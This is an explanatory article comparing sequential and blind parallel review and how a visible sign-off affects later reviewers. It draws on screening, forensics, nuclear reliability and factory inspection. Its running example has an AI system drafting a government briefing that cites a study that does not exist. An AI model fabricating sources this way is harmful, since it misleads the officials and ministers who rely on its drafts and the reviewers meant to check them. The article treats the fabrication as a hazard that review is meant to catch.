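# Sequential and blind parallel review: how an earlier sign-off affects the next reviewer

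## What are sequential and blind parallel review?

Sequential review and blind parallel review are two ways of having several people or computer systems check the same piece of work before it takes effect. In sequential review they check it one after another, and each can usually see what the earlier ones decided. In blind parallel review they check it separately, and nobody sees another's conclusion before recording their own. Organisations add reviewers to catch errors that one reviewer would miss, but a reviewer who knows a colleague has approved the work may check it differently from one who doesn't. Researchers have studied the difference in fields including manufacturing, nursing, radiology, pathology and software.

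Suppose an AI system in a government department drafts a short briefing on a change to housing subsidies. An analyst, a lawyer and the head of the department must each approve the draft before the minister signs it. The draft cites a study that does not exist. Bhattacharya (2026) reports on AI-generated text and citations that slipped into official documents in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*. The analyst misses the citation and initials the cover sheet. The lawyer then sees one set of initials when reviewing the draft, and the department head sees two.

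A verdict is a reviewer's recorded conclusion, either an approval (a sign-off) or an objection. The three officials form an approval chain, the set of reviewers whose approval the work needs. Much of the relevant evidence comes from breast screening, where two specialists read each woman's X-rays. In that setting, an objection is a decision to recall the woman for further tests, and an approval is a decision not to recall her.

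### When reviewers work and what they can see

The department could organise its three checks in any of these ways:

| Design | When reviewers work | What they can see | The briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential visible review | One after another | The earlier verdicts | The lawyer opens the draft with the analyst's initials on the cover sheet |
| Sequential blind review | One after another | No earlier verdicts | The lawyer opens the draft after the analyst has finished, and the cover sheet is blank |
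| Blind parallel review | Separately, on the same version | No other verdict until they have recorded their own | All three receive the draft on Monday and file their verdicts privately |

These designs depend on two separate choices, when the second reviewer checks the work and whether they can see the first reviewer's sign-off. People often conflate these choices because in an office the draft and the first reviewer's initials travel on the same sheet of paper. The draft and initials can be kept apart, so a second check can come a week after the first and still be blind.

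Blind review can be simple to arrange. In English breast screening, software described by Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* has a blind setting that displays the word "Entered" where the first reader's opinion would otherwise appear. The second reader learns only that someone has read the images. They could still look through the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think that few have the time. Fingerprint examiners have a stricter version in OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019), a draft standard from a US forensic science body. A blind verifier receives only unmarked images, with none of the first examiner's notes or conclusions. The laboratory may reveal the first conclusion after the verifier has documented their own.

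Reviewers can also work at the same time and in full view of each other. For example, one nurse reads a prescription aloud while another checks the label, and then they swap roles. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) lists this among several procedures that hospitals all call a double check. Two pilots watching one autopilot are in a similar position. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) calls the pilots' arrangement parallel redundancy, so "parallel" in that literature means only that people work at the same time, not that they work blind.

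Some designs fall between visible and blind. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examines a Scottish screening service where the second reader starts blind but may choose to look at the first reader's opinion and identity. The service kept no usable record of who looked. A department could easily create the same arrangement by accident, for instance by hiding the initials on the cover sheet but leaving the analyst's comments visible in the margin.

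Sources also use the word "independent" differently. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* uses it strictly, for a second check in which two people verify the same information separately and neither knows the other's result. Cooper and colleagues use it to mean little more than that two people each looked. They describe English mammograms as independently read by two people, although the second reader was blind for only about a third of the women in their data.

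Even strict blindness has a limit, which Pfeiffer and colleagues describe for medication checks. A colleague can recount a nurse's pills without hearing the first number, which keeps the second count independent. But a colleague who compares a label with a prescription has to read both, and reading the label already suggests what the prescription should contain. The lawyer has the same problem. Blind review can hide the analyst's verdict from the lawyer but not the draft, and a fluent draft with a plausible citation may be persuasive by itself. The lawyer's review would be closer to an independent recount if the lawyer worked out the legal position before opening the briefing.

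The timing of reviews matters regardless of what the reviewers can see. In a sequence, the draft can change between reviews. For example, the analyst might correct a cost figure on Monday, and the lawyer would read the corrected version on Tuesday. An early objection can also spare later reviewers from reading a draft that will be rewritten. In blind parallel review, all three reviewers read the same version, so they may all spend time on the same wrong figure, and someone then has to merge three sets of comments.

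### Errors found and false objections

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of real errors the reviewer finds. If the briefing contains four errors and the analyst finds two, the analyst's detection rate is 50%. If the lawyer also finds two, one of which the analyst found too, the pair have found three of the four, so their detection rate as a group is 75%. The gain from a second reviewer therefore depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors.

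A false objection is an objection to something sound. For example, the lawyer strikes out a genuine study because its title looks odd, or a screening reader recalls a healthy woman for more tests. Any comparison of review designs needs both the detection rate and the rate of false objections, since a reviewer who objected to every sentence would have a detection rate of 100% but be useless.

Both measures also require knowing the correct answers. In an experiment, the researcher plants the errors and can count them. In screening, Cooper and colleagues used biopsies to confirm cancers among the recalled women, and cancers that appeared within three years of screening to estimate what the readers had missed. A department has no equivalent and learns about only some of the errors that got through, when a journalist or an opposition researcher finds them, so it never knows the total.

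The measured success of a review also depends on whether one counts errors or documents. Suppose the lawyer objects to a sound paragraph and overlooks the false citation. The briefing stops, so a count of flawed documents would include it as a success, even though nobody has found the error.

### Turning several verdicts into one decision

Suppose the analyst approves, the lawyer objects and the department head approves. Whether the briefing reaches the minister depends on the rule for combining their verdicts, and three rules are common.

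Under the first rule one objection stops the work. This is what it means to say that each of the three must approve, and it is the ordinary rule for approval chains. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed it in the 1980s under the name "hierarchy". As *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises their argument, such a chain filters out bad proposals but may reject good ones too, and whether that is a good bargain depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The opposite arrangement, in which a single approval is enough, has the customary name "polyarchy", according to *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026). (Readers who follow up this literature should watch the vocabulary. In organisational economics a false positive is a bad proposal that the organisation accepts. In screening it is a healthy person whom the readers recall, which is a false objection and so the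 reverse kind of mistake.)

A majority can decide instead. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* defines this as choosing the option with more than half of the votes, and applies the rule to simulated groups of every odd size from 3 to 35, so that no vote can tie. Under this rule, the briefing goes ahead by two votes to one. That seems reasonable when reviewers are interchangeable, as fingerprint examiners roughly are, but much less so when only the lawyer can tell whether the proposal is legal.

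The remaining rule is arbitration, in which a third reviewer or a group decides when two verdicts differ. All the English screening centres in Cooper and colleagues' data used it. A third reader decided at 13 of them, and a group of two or more reached a consensus at 33. The arbiter need not be blind. In the Scottish service, the arbiter reviews the images together with both readers' assessments. In the department, a deputy secretary might read the lawyer's objection and the analyst's approval and then decide.

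The rule for combining reviews is a separate choice from what reviewers can see, but the two interact. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of organisations made up of humans and AI agents, treats them as separate settings. The agents' reviews are public in one version and private in another, and in both a human arbiter decides whenever a review disagrees with the proposal. An arbiter who acts only on disagreement never sees the cases where a visible approval led the next reviewer to agree. A further version of the model addresses this by also sending the arbiter a random 25% of the unanimous cases.

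### Looking less and agreeing more

A visible approval could affect the next reviewer in two ways that people often confuse. A lawyer who sees the analyst's initials may check less carefully, skimming the footnotes, skipping the annex, and finishing in ten minutes instead of thirty. Or the lawyer may check just as carefully but interpret the findings differently. For example, the lawyer may search for a cited study without success and conclude that the analyst must have had access to an unpublished copy.

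The first possibility is close to what psychologists call social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. The second is anchoring, in which an earlier verdict influences a later judgement. In both cases, the lawyer approves and the false citation goes to the department head.

Research on how radiologists miss abnormalities makes a similar distinction. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe a classification that Harold Kundel and colleagues based on eye-movement recordings. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, they stay on it or keep returning to it, but the reader still does not report it. A reviewer who looks less should make more search errors and probably more recognition errors, while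 one who defers to an earlier approval should make more decision errors.

A reviewer who looks less will find fewer real errors and raise fewer false objections, because they come across fewer things to object to. A reviewer who looks everywhere but demands stronger grounds before contradicting a colleague will also do both. Verdicts alone cannot distinguish the two, so a researcher also has to measure how much each reviewer looks. Cymek did this with simulated X-ray images that stayed blurred except inside a small rectangle around the mouse pointer, so participants had to move the pointer over an area to inspect it. The computer could log how much of each image a participant had uncovered and for how long, separately from what the participant marked. For a briefing, the nearest equivalent would be a log of the pages and sources each reviewer opened, which is cruder because a reviewer may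 open a page without reading it.

If the analyst's verdict is hidden, the lawyer can't defer to it but may still know that an analyst has checked the draft, and that knowledge might be enough to make the lawyer skim. Blind reviewers usually know that someone else is reviewing the same work. In Cymek's blind experiment, team members' screens showed the words "first inspection" or "second inspection" at the top.

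There is also a reasonable case for letting reviewers see earlier verdicts. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) notes that when jurors vote in turn, later jurors may ignore their own evidence and follow the early consensus, but they also have more information. An approval from a competent analyst is evidence that a briefing is sound. Suppose that 20 of every 100 briefings contain a serious error, and that the analyst objects to 14 of those 20 and, mistakenly, to 8 of the 80 sound ones. The analyst then approves 78 briefings, of which 6 are flawed, so an approved briefing has about an 8% chance of being flawed, compared with 20% before the analyst's review. A lawyer who relaxes a little on seeing the analyst's initials is responding to a real difference, but the department employs the lawyer to catch those six flawed briefings.

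In the same figures, the analyst objects to 22 briefings, and 14 of them (about 64%) are flawed. When errors are uncommon, an objection from a reasonably good reviewer shifts the odds of a flaw far more than an approval does, so visible objections need separate study.

An objection also usually identifies a specific place to check. If the analyst writes "cannot find this study" beside footnote 12, the lawyer can settle the matter in a few minutes by checking that footnote. The only way to test an approval is to do the whole check again. A visible objection can therefore change where the next reviewer looks, as well as how much they check. Cymek notes that a mark on part of an image lets a second inspector verify that spot and pay less attention to the rest. A general warning that something is wrong somewhere would not have this effect, because the inspector would still have to check everything.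 For the same reason, a lawyer who deals carefully with footnote 12 may read footnote 13 less carefully.

When reviewers work in sequence and can see earlier verdicts, and one objection stops the work, later reviewers rarely see an objection. If the analyst objects, the draft goes back for correction, so every verdict on the version that reaches the department head is an approval. In breast screening, by contrast, the first reader's decision to recall does not end the process, so an unblinded second reader sees both recalls and non-recalls. A study of how readers respond to a visible recall therefore measures their response to a situation the department head seldom faces, and averaging over recalls and non-recalls could hide an effect that only one of them has.

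## How much can a second reviewer add?

Suppose the analyst and the lawyer each miss 20% of the errors in a briefing. If their misses are independent, the lawyer misses 20% of the errors the analyst missed, the same rate as for any other error, so 4% of all errors get past both. The second reviewer raises the detection rate from 80% to 96%, and a third independent reviewer with the same miss rate would raise it to 99.2%.

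The second reviewer also adds false objections. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of sound items, and one objection stops an item, both reviewers approve a sound item 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The pair therefore stop 9.75% of sound items, almost double the rate for one reviewer.

Whether a second review is worthwhile depends partly on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 factual claims are wrong. The analyst alone would find 80 of the wrong claims and object to 45 sound ones. The lawyer would add 16 wrong claims and about 43 sound ones. So 64% of the analyst's objections would be correct, but only 27% of the lawyer's additional ones. This assumes a constant 20% miss rate, although inspectors may miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. A department may still want to catch those 16 errors, because rechecking a sound claim takes a few minutes and a false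 claim that reaches a minister can do far more harm. Requiring both reviewers to object before the work stops would cut false objections to 0.25% of sound claims, but the pair would then stop only 64% of errors, fewer than the analyst would alone.

All these figures assume independence. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* describes the same calculation in industrial inspection, where a 90% chance of detecting a flaw appears to become 99% after a second look, and calls the belief behind it a widespread misconception. The second look isn't independent of the first, because whatever hid the flaw the first time may hide it again. Statistical Engineering goes too far, though, in concluding that repeated inspections don't improve detection at all, since the pair do better than the first reviewer alone if the second finds even one error that the first missed.

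Some experimental evidence suggests that a second reviewer helps but that further reviewers add little. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes a controlled experiment on code inspections by Porter and colleagues, in which two inspectors were significantly more effective than one, but four were little better than two. This suggests that the inspectors' misses were not independent. If each inspector independently missed half the defects, two would find 75% of them and four would find 94%.

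### Why blind reviewers miss the same errors

Some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors in the department's briefings are easy, such as a column of figures that doesn't add up, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other half are hard, such as a plausible citation to a study that does not exist, and each reviewer misses 35%. The average miss rate is still 20%. Out of 1,000 errors, the analyst misses 25 easy ones and 175 hard ones. The lawyer, working blind, misses 5% of those 25 and 35% of those 175, which comes to about 62. The joint miss rate is therefore 6.25%, higher than the 4% expected if all errors were equally hard to find.

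The lawyer misses 20% of all errors but 31% of the errors that the analyst missed, because seven in eight of those are hard. Dependence is the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes another's more likely. Here it arises even though neither reviewer has influenced the other.

In general, if a reviewer has a chance p of missing a particular error, two blind reviewers both miss it with probability p². Averaging over all the errors gives:

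joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate

The variance is the average squared distance of p from its mean. In the example, both kinds of error lie 15 percentage points from the mean, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. A variance is never negative, so uneven difficulty can only raise the joint miss rate above what simple multiplication gives.

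The result comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), which studied programs rather than reviewers. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately, running every version and taking the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee considered, for each possible input, the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. They proved that even if the programmers are a random sample and work independently, their versions fail independently only if that proportion is the same for practically every input, so working separately is not enough to make people's mistakes independent.

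Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficulty varies across real inputs, so they tried a range of assumed patterns. A department lacks the same measurements for its briefings, so it can use the formula to explain why shared misses occur but not to predict how many to expect. The formula also assumes that both reviewers find the same errors hard. If the lawyer finds easy what the analyst finds hard, a covariance replaces the variance. That covariance can be negative, and the pair would then miss fewer than 4%. The original formula is likely to fit better when reviewers have similar training, or when they are AI models that share errors.

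Uneven difficulty affects which improvements are worth making. If a new checklist cuts everyone's miss rate for easy errors from 5% to 1%, each reviewer's average miss rate falls from 20% to 18%, but the joint rate falls only from 6.25% to 6.13%. Training that instead cuts the miss rate for hard errors from 35% to 31% also brings each reviewer's average to 18%, but it lowers the joint rate to 4.93%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on Eckhardt and Lee's model, examines a related trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

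Under majority voting, adding reviewers can make an error more likely to be missed. If 60% of reviewers would miss a particular error, a majority of a blind panel of three will miss it 64.8% of the time, and larger panels will miss it more often. If one objection is enough to stop the work, the same three reviewers let the error through only 21.6% of the time.

Shared difficulty also limits what hiding verdicts can achieve. If a lawyer who sees the analyst's initials misses 60% of the errors the analyst missed, hiding the initials in the example above could lower that figure to 31%, but not to 20%, because the hard errors are still hard to spot. Anyone who judges blind review against the 4% expected under independence will wrongly conclude that it failed, even if it removed all of the first verdict's influence.

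### Dependence levels from the nuclear industry

Nuclear safety analysts have long used a simple set of equations for dependence. They come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), a guide to estimating the chance of human error in a plant. Swain and Guttmann distinguished five levels of dependence between one task and the next. For each level, an equation converts k, the chance of failing at a task considered by itself, into the chance of failing at it when the previous task has failed. If the two tasks are a first and a second review, and each reviewer alone would miss 20% of errors, the equations give these results:

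| Level of dependence | Equation | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Share of all errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five equations have the same form. Each is a weighted average of k and certain failure, with a weight of 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1 on certain failure. This is like a lawyer sometimes copying the analyst's verdict and otherwise checking as usual. At high dependence, the lawyer copies half the time.

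The moderate level gives almost the same result as the example with easy and hard errors, although nobody in that example copied anything. A figure of 31% therefore can't show by itself whether the second reviewer deferred to the first or struggled with the same errors. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that one number could describe dependence, because the chance of a shared failure probably varies between inputs.

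Dependence between reviewers raises the joint miss rate proportionately more when the reviewers are good. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, low dependence raises the joint miss rate by only a fifth. If each misses 1%, both would miss 1 error in 10,000 under independence, about 6 under low dependence, about 15 under moderate dependence and about 50 under high dependence. A department with reviewers this good could therefore underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of 50 if it multiplied their individual miss rates together.

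The levels come from expert judgement. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the weights. Swain and Guttmann chose them to give believable answers. An earlier scheme had put the three middle levels at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from independence to certain failure, but they dropped it because even low dependence gave results far from independence. They recommended revising the weights as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

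Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights from an experiment. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor, because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the weight on certain failure ranged from 20% to 100%, above the moderate level in every case. These estimates are fragile, since each rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions. Yang and Park set the basic failure rate at 0.1%, a standard value, because they assumed that earlier actions had already affected the rates they measured. One action failed in a third of the trials, and using that as its basic rate would reduce one of the weights from 53% to about 30%. The actions in each pair were successive steps by the same student, so the experiment doesn't measure how one reviewer affects another.

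Choosing a level of dependence for a particular check takes judgement too. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking their own tax return. If the person adds a column of figures from top to bottom again, dependence on the first attempt is high, and if they add from the bottom up, it is low. After a day's gap, the second sum is practically independent of the first. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way the next day.

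### What happens along a longer chain

Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, discuss a simplified method that uses the same five levels and has a special rule for chains of checkers. Once an error has got past the person who made it and a first checker, the rule requires at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third. Suppose all three officials would miss 20% of errors on their own. At these minimum levels, the analyst, as first checker, misses 20% of errors, the lawyer misses 31% of those, and the department head misses 60% of the errors the lawyer missed. About 3.8% of errors reach the minister, compared with 0.8% if the three were independent.

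Whaley and Kelly would apply the rule more narrowly, only to checkers who stand beside the operator and whose relationship gives a reason to expect dependence, such as two people who know and trust each other and fill in no form for the second check. They also allow a lower level of dependence if the user records a good reason. The rule would imply 3.8% for a chain of that kind, but no one has measured the figure for officials reading briefings.

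Even without any such rule, later reviewers add less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. In the example with easy and hard errors, a third blind reviewer misses about 34% of the errors that got past the first two, and about 2.2% of all errors get past all three. With more reviewers, each new reviewer's miss rate for the remaining errors approaches 35%, the rate for hard errors.

For larger tasks, Whaley and Kelly trace dependence to a mistaken understanding that persists from one task to the next. An operator who has misdiagnosed the problem is more likely to fail at the next task, but one who understands the situation and makes a slip is not. A new crew or a long delay does not guarantee independence, because the same belief may be common across an organisation. New information can remove the dependence if it is strong enough to change people's minds. In their example, operators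 overlook a falling coolant level, but the pumps later malfunction and set off alarms. They judge that the alarms would force the operators to think again, so they set dependence to zero for the next step. For the lawyer, the text of the statute could be new information of this kind.

### Estimating how many errors both reviewers missed

A department that keeps each reviewer's list of errors can try to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small.

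Suppose the analyst finds 16 errors and the lawyer, working blind, finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. The lawyer has found 12 of the analyst's 16, or 75%. If the lawyer also found 75% of all the errors, the total is 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20. The general formula, which statisticians call the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is:

estimated total = (errors the first reviewer found × errors the second found) ÷ errors both found

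The two lists contain 19 different errors (16 + 15 − 12), so about one remains unfound.

If the lawyer sees the analyst's list, confirms all 16 errors and adds none, the estimate becomes 16 × 16 ÷ 16 = 16, so no errors seem to remain. If the briefing contains 20 errors, the estimate misses four. If the lawyer adds one new error, the estimate rises to 16 × 17 ÷ 16 = 17, but the two lists now contain 17 errors, so again none seem to remain. Whenever the second reviewer accepts the whole first list, the estimated number of unfound errors is zero, regardless of how many there are.

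A visible list can also distort the estimate in the other direction. If the lawyer treats the errors the analyst found as dealt with and records only new ones, the two lists have no errors in common and the formula divides by zero. The same thing happens if someone corrects the draft between the two reviews. The method requires both reviewers to work blind on the same version and to list individual errors, not just give a verdict.

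### How well the estimate works with two inspectors

El Emam and Laitenberger tested six versions of capture-recapture in a computer simulation of two-person software inspections. Each simulated document contained 30 defects. They varied the inspectors' ability, the difficulty of the defects and the proportion of hard ones, and simulated 1,000 inspections for each of the 48 combinations.

The best version was Chapman's, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For the briefing it gives 19.9, almost the same as before, but it still produces a number when the lists have nothing in common, which matters with only two inspectors. In some of the hardest combinations, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate failed in more than 900 of the 1,000 runs.

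Even Chapman's version gave very inaccurate estimates when some defects were much harder to find than others. The following results are for two able inspectors, each with a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The number found is the average calculated from these chances, and the estimated total is the median from the simulation.

| Hard defects among the 30 | Found by the pair | Estimated total | Apparently remaining | Actually remaining |
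|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 18 |

In all three cases, about two defects seem to remain. This estimate is too low when defects vary in difficulty, because the reviewers find mostly the same easy ones, and a larger overlap between their lists lowers the estimate. The variance raises the number of defects that both reviewers find, just as it raises the number that both miss. A calculation from the variance alone predicts that the estimates in the second and third rows will be 26% and 51% too low, close to the 27% and 53% in the simulation.

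When the difference in difficulty was smaller, with a 48% chance of finding an easy defect and 32% for a hard one, the median estimate was only 10% too low. But even a slightly low total can greatly understate how many errors are left to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors with miss rates of 5% and 35%, the estimated total would be about 966, only 3% too low. The two reviewers would have found about 938, so 28 would seem to remain when the true number is 62.

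El Emam and Laitenberger argue that the estimate only needs to be good enough for deciding whether to inspect a document again. By that standard, Chapman's version did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. One threshold they used was 57%, the average share of defects that code inspections find, according to a literature review. A manager who required at least 57% would still make the wrong decision in the third row of the table, where the pair appear to have found 88% of the defects but have found only 41%. But El Emam and Laitenberger also report an earlier study, which used data from an experiment with real inspectors. Every version tried with two inspectors gave estimates that were too low, and the researchers concluded that none was suitable.

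A simpler approach is to ask reviewers what share of the defects they think they have found. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, asked 30 professional software engineers at Bosch Telecom this question after each had inspected some code. The median error in their estimates of total defects was zero, and decisions based on the estimates were consistently better than never inspecting again. Individual engineers could still have made large errors in both directions. But a reviewer can make such an estimate without a second reviewer's list. The department could ask the lawyer for one, preferably before the lawyer sees the analyst's initials, since a visible approval might make the lawyer more confident that little remains to be found.

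## What did factories learn from inspecting the same item twice?

The calculations above assume that a reviewer's miss rate stays the same however many errors are left to find. Factory inspectors often miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and the first inspection has usually removed most of them before the second begins. Engineers call the resulting drop in detection between inspections the fault-rate effect.

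Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, cites an example from a 1957 paper by Belbin. A first inspection of ball bearings found 63% of the defects, and a repeat inspection found a further 16%, or about 43% of those that remained. The lower detection rate may be only partly due to defects being rarer the second time, since the remaining ones were probably harder to see. Belbin didn't state whether the repeat inspection was independent, so the inspectors may have relied on the earlier check.

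### Why a careful inspector misses more when faults are rare

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Suppose an inspector sees a faint mark on a glass screen that could be a crack or a reflection. Cracked screens look worse on average, but some intact screens look worse than some cracked ones. The inspector therefore needs a threshold for how bad a screen must look before they reject it. With a higher threshold, they reject fewer intact screens but miss more cracks. The threshold can change without affecting sensitivity, which is the ability to tell cracked screens from intact ones.

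The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. In the standard theory, an inspector should reject an item when its appearance is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where:

β = (share of items that are sound ÷ share that are faulty) × (cost of a false objection ÷ cost of a missed fault)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty and a missed fault costs 3.3 times as much as a false objection. Then β is 9 ÷ 3.3, or about 2.7. With a suitable level of sensitivity, an inspector using this threshold detects 80% of faults and objects to 5% of sound items. (For comparison, the 82 inspectors of nuclear-weapon parts tested by See, in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, rejected 85% of the defective ones.)

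The items that pass contain 20 faulty ones and 855 sound ones. There are now 43 sound items for every faulty one, so the best β for the next inspector is about 13. If each inspector has the same sensitivity, knows the fault rate and chooses the best threshold, the results are:

| Inspection | Faulty items arriving | Faults detected | Sound items rejected | Faulty share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
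| First | 100 | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Second | 20 | 59% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Third | 8.3 | 45% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The second inspector catches about 12 of the 20 remaining faults. Using the first inspector's threshold, the second would catch 16 but reject 33 more sound items, which isn't worth it at these costs. The detection rate nearly halves over three inspections, although every inspector works equally hard and none defers to a colleague.

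### What the early experiments measured

Harris (1968) gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task, each with a different defect rate. The groups with lower defect rates detected a smaller share of the defects. Baker and Schuck (1975) reanalysed the data and found no significant difference in sensitivity between the groups, so they argued that accuracy had not changed. Embrey points out that the two papers meant different things by accuracy, and attributes Harris's result to inspectors adjusting their thresholds to the defect rate. Baker and Schuck's measure assumed that sound and defective items vary equally in appearance, but they had not checked this.

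Fox and Haslegrave (1969) studied factory inspectors who checked screws for several kinds of fault. When the screws were stationary, detection rose linearly with the proportion of faulty screws. On a conveyor moving at 52 feet a minute, the proportion made no significant difference to detection. Embrey suggests that the conveyor's speed may have masked the effect.

Drury and Addison (1973) studied a glassworks where inspectors examined every item and special examiners then rechecked samples of both the accepted and the rejected items. The results covered 12 weeks up to and including a change that gave inspectors the examiners' findings much sooner, and the 11 weeks after it. Inspectors detected a smaller share of faults when faults were rarer, but their thresholds followed the fault rate as the theory predicts only after the feedback became faster. Even then, the inspectors may have been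 trying to keep the share of faulty glass leaving the factory constant, since managers judged them partly on that. The data also combined all the inspectors, so they can't show how any individual behaved.

Not every experiment found that inspectors adjusted to the defect rate. Wallack and Adams (1969) had seven inspectors check electrical cables in batches that were 5% to 35% defective. On Embrey's reading of the data, the inspectors did not change their thresholds to suit each rate. They had earned only notional points for good decisions, and their training hadn't included all of the defect rates. In Embrey's own laboratory studies, people adjusted to a change in the defect rate between sessions if they received feedback, and to a change within a session if someone warned them.

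Given these results, the table above is a guide to the direction of the fault-rate effect, not its size. Reviewers in an office that rarely learns which errors got through have little basis for setting a threshold. They might think errors are rarer than they are and miss more than the theory predicts, or keep working as if errors were common and miss fewer.

Wilkinson (1964) proposed a possible remedy for the rarity of faults, which is to add artificial ones to raise the apparent fault rate. This should help inspectors catch more faults but also lead them to raise more false objections, so Embrey recommends it only where false objections do little harm and staff can easily separate the planted faults from real ones. A department could plant a few wrong figures in practice briefings, but it would need a reliable way to keep them out of the minister's papers.

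### Separating rarity from deference

If the analyst's corrections remove most of the errors from a briefing, the lawyer may detect a smaller share of the rest even if the cover sheet is blank. So a record of later reviewers catching fewer errors doesn't prove that visible approvals cause the problem. Giving every reviewer the original draft would remove the fault-rate effect, but hiding the analyst's initials wouldn't, because the corrected draft would still contain fewer errors.

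To measure how seeing an earlier approval affects reviewers, an experiment must give two groups the same items with the same errors and show the approvals to only one group. Both groups must also have the same training, time, incentives and feedback. If the group that sees the approvals gets a corrected batch and the other gets an uncorrected one, any difference in their results could come from the approvals, the number of errors or how hard the errors are to find.

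Even when the items are identical, a visible approval is evidence that an item is sound. Here it lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.3%, so a reviewer who knows this should require stronger evidence before objecting. To separate that response from deference or reduced effort, the researcher could use only approved items and tell both groups that 2.3% are faulty. The approvals would then add no information about the overall fault rate, so any remaining difference between the groups would need another explanation.

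Social pressure can also move the threshold. Embrey cites McKenzie and Pugh (1957), who found that workmates often persuade inspectors to change their judgements when quality has not changed. The pressure can produce false objections as well as missed faults. If production workers try to trick an inspector they don't respect, the inspector may start rejecting some of their good work. Supervisors could discover this by testing the inspector, but they may be reluctant to do so when relations between the two departments are already poor.

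### The two-inspector problem

A factory with two inspectors can have the second check every item or only those the first accepted, and it can reject an item after one objection or require two. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker, 1986) used a mathematical model to compare various ways of combining two inspectors.

Their model treats each inspector as a signal detector with a payoff matrix, which assigns a positive or negative value to each of four outcomes: accepting or rejecting a sound item, and accepting or rejecting a faulty one. These payoffs determine where an inspector should set the threshold for rejecting an item. The researchers used an optimisation program to find the best payoff matrix for each inspector, then evaluated the combinations with those payoffs.

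Two inspectors did better than one, as expected, but the method of combining them changed the system's performance by only 5% to 10%. The best method also stayed much the same when the quality of incoming items changed, provided the payoffs were optimised for each inspector.

A simple calculation suggests why the combining rule might matter so little. It assumes that two equally sensitive inspectors check the same 1,000 items blind and judge them independently. The total penalty below counts each false objection as 1 and each missed fault as 3.3.

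| Arrangement | Faults caught | Sound items rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 80% | 5% | 111 |
| Two, one objection rejects, thresholds unchanged | 96% | 9.8% | 101 |
| Two, both must object, thresholds unchanged | 64% | 0.3% | 121 |
| Two, one objection rejects, best thresholds | 89% | 4.0% | 72 |
| Two, both must object, best thresholds | 88% | 2.9% | 66 |

If two inspectors keep the thresholds they would use alone, it matters a good deal whether one objection is enough or both must object, and requiring both is worse than having one inspector. If they adjust their thresholds to the rule, the two rules perform almost equally well. When one objection is enough, each inspector should need stronger evidence to object than they would alone, and would detect only 67% of faults individually. A lower individual detection rate in a team therefore doesn't prove laziness,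 since it may be part of an arrangement that catches more faults overall.

Drury and colleagues assumed that inspectors are "conservative", which in research on judgement usually means that they adjust too little to new evidence. On that reading, a conservative second inspector would show a weaker fault-rate effect. For example, one who moved the threshold only half the theoretically optimal distance (on a logarithmic scale) would detect about 70% of the remaining faults instead of 59%. The degree of conservatism affected the system's performance even less than the method of combination did. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) later applied the same kind of model to a human working with an automated inspector.

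### How many inspections are enough?
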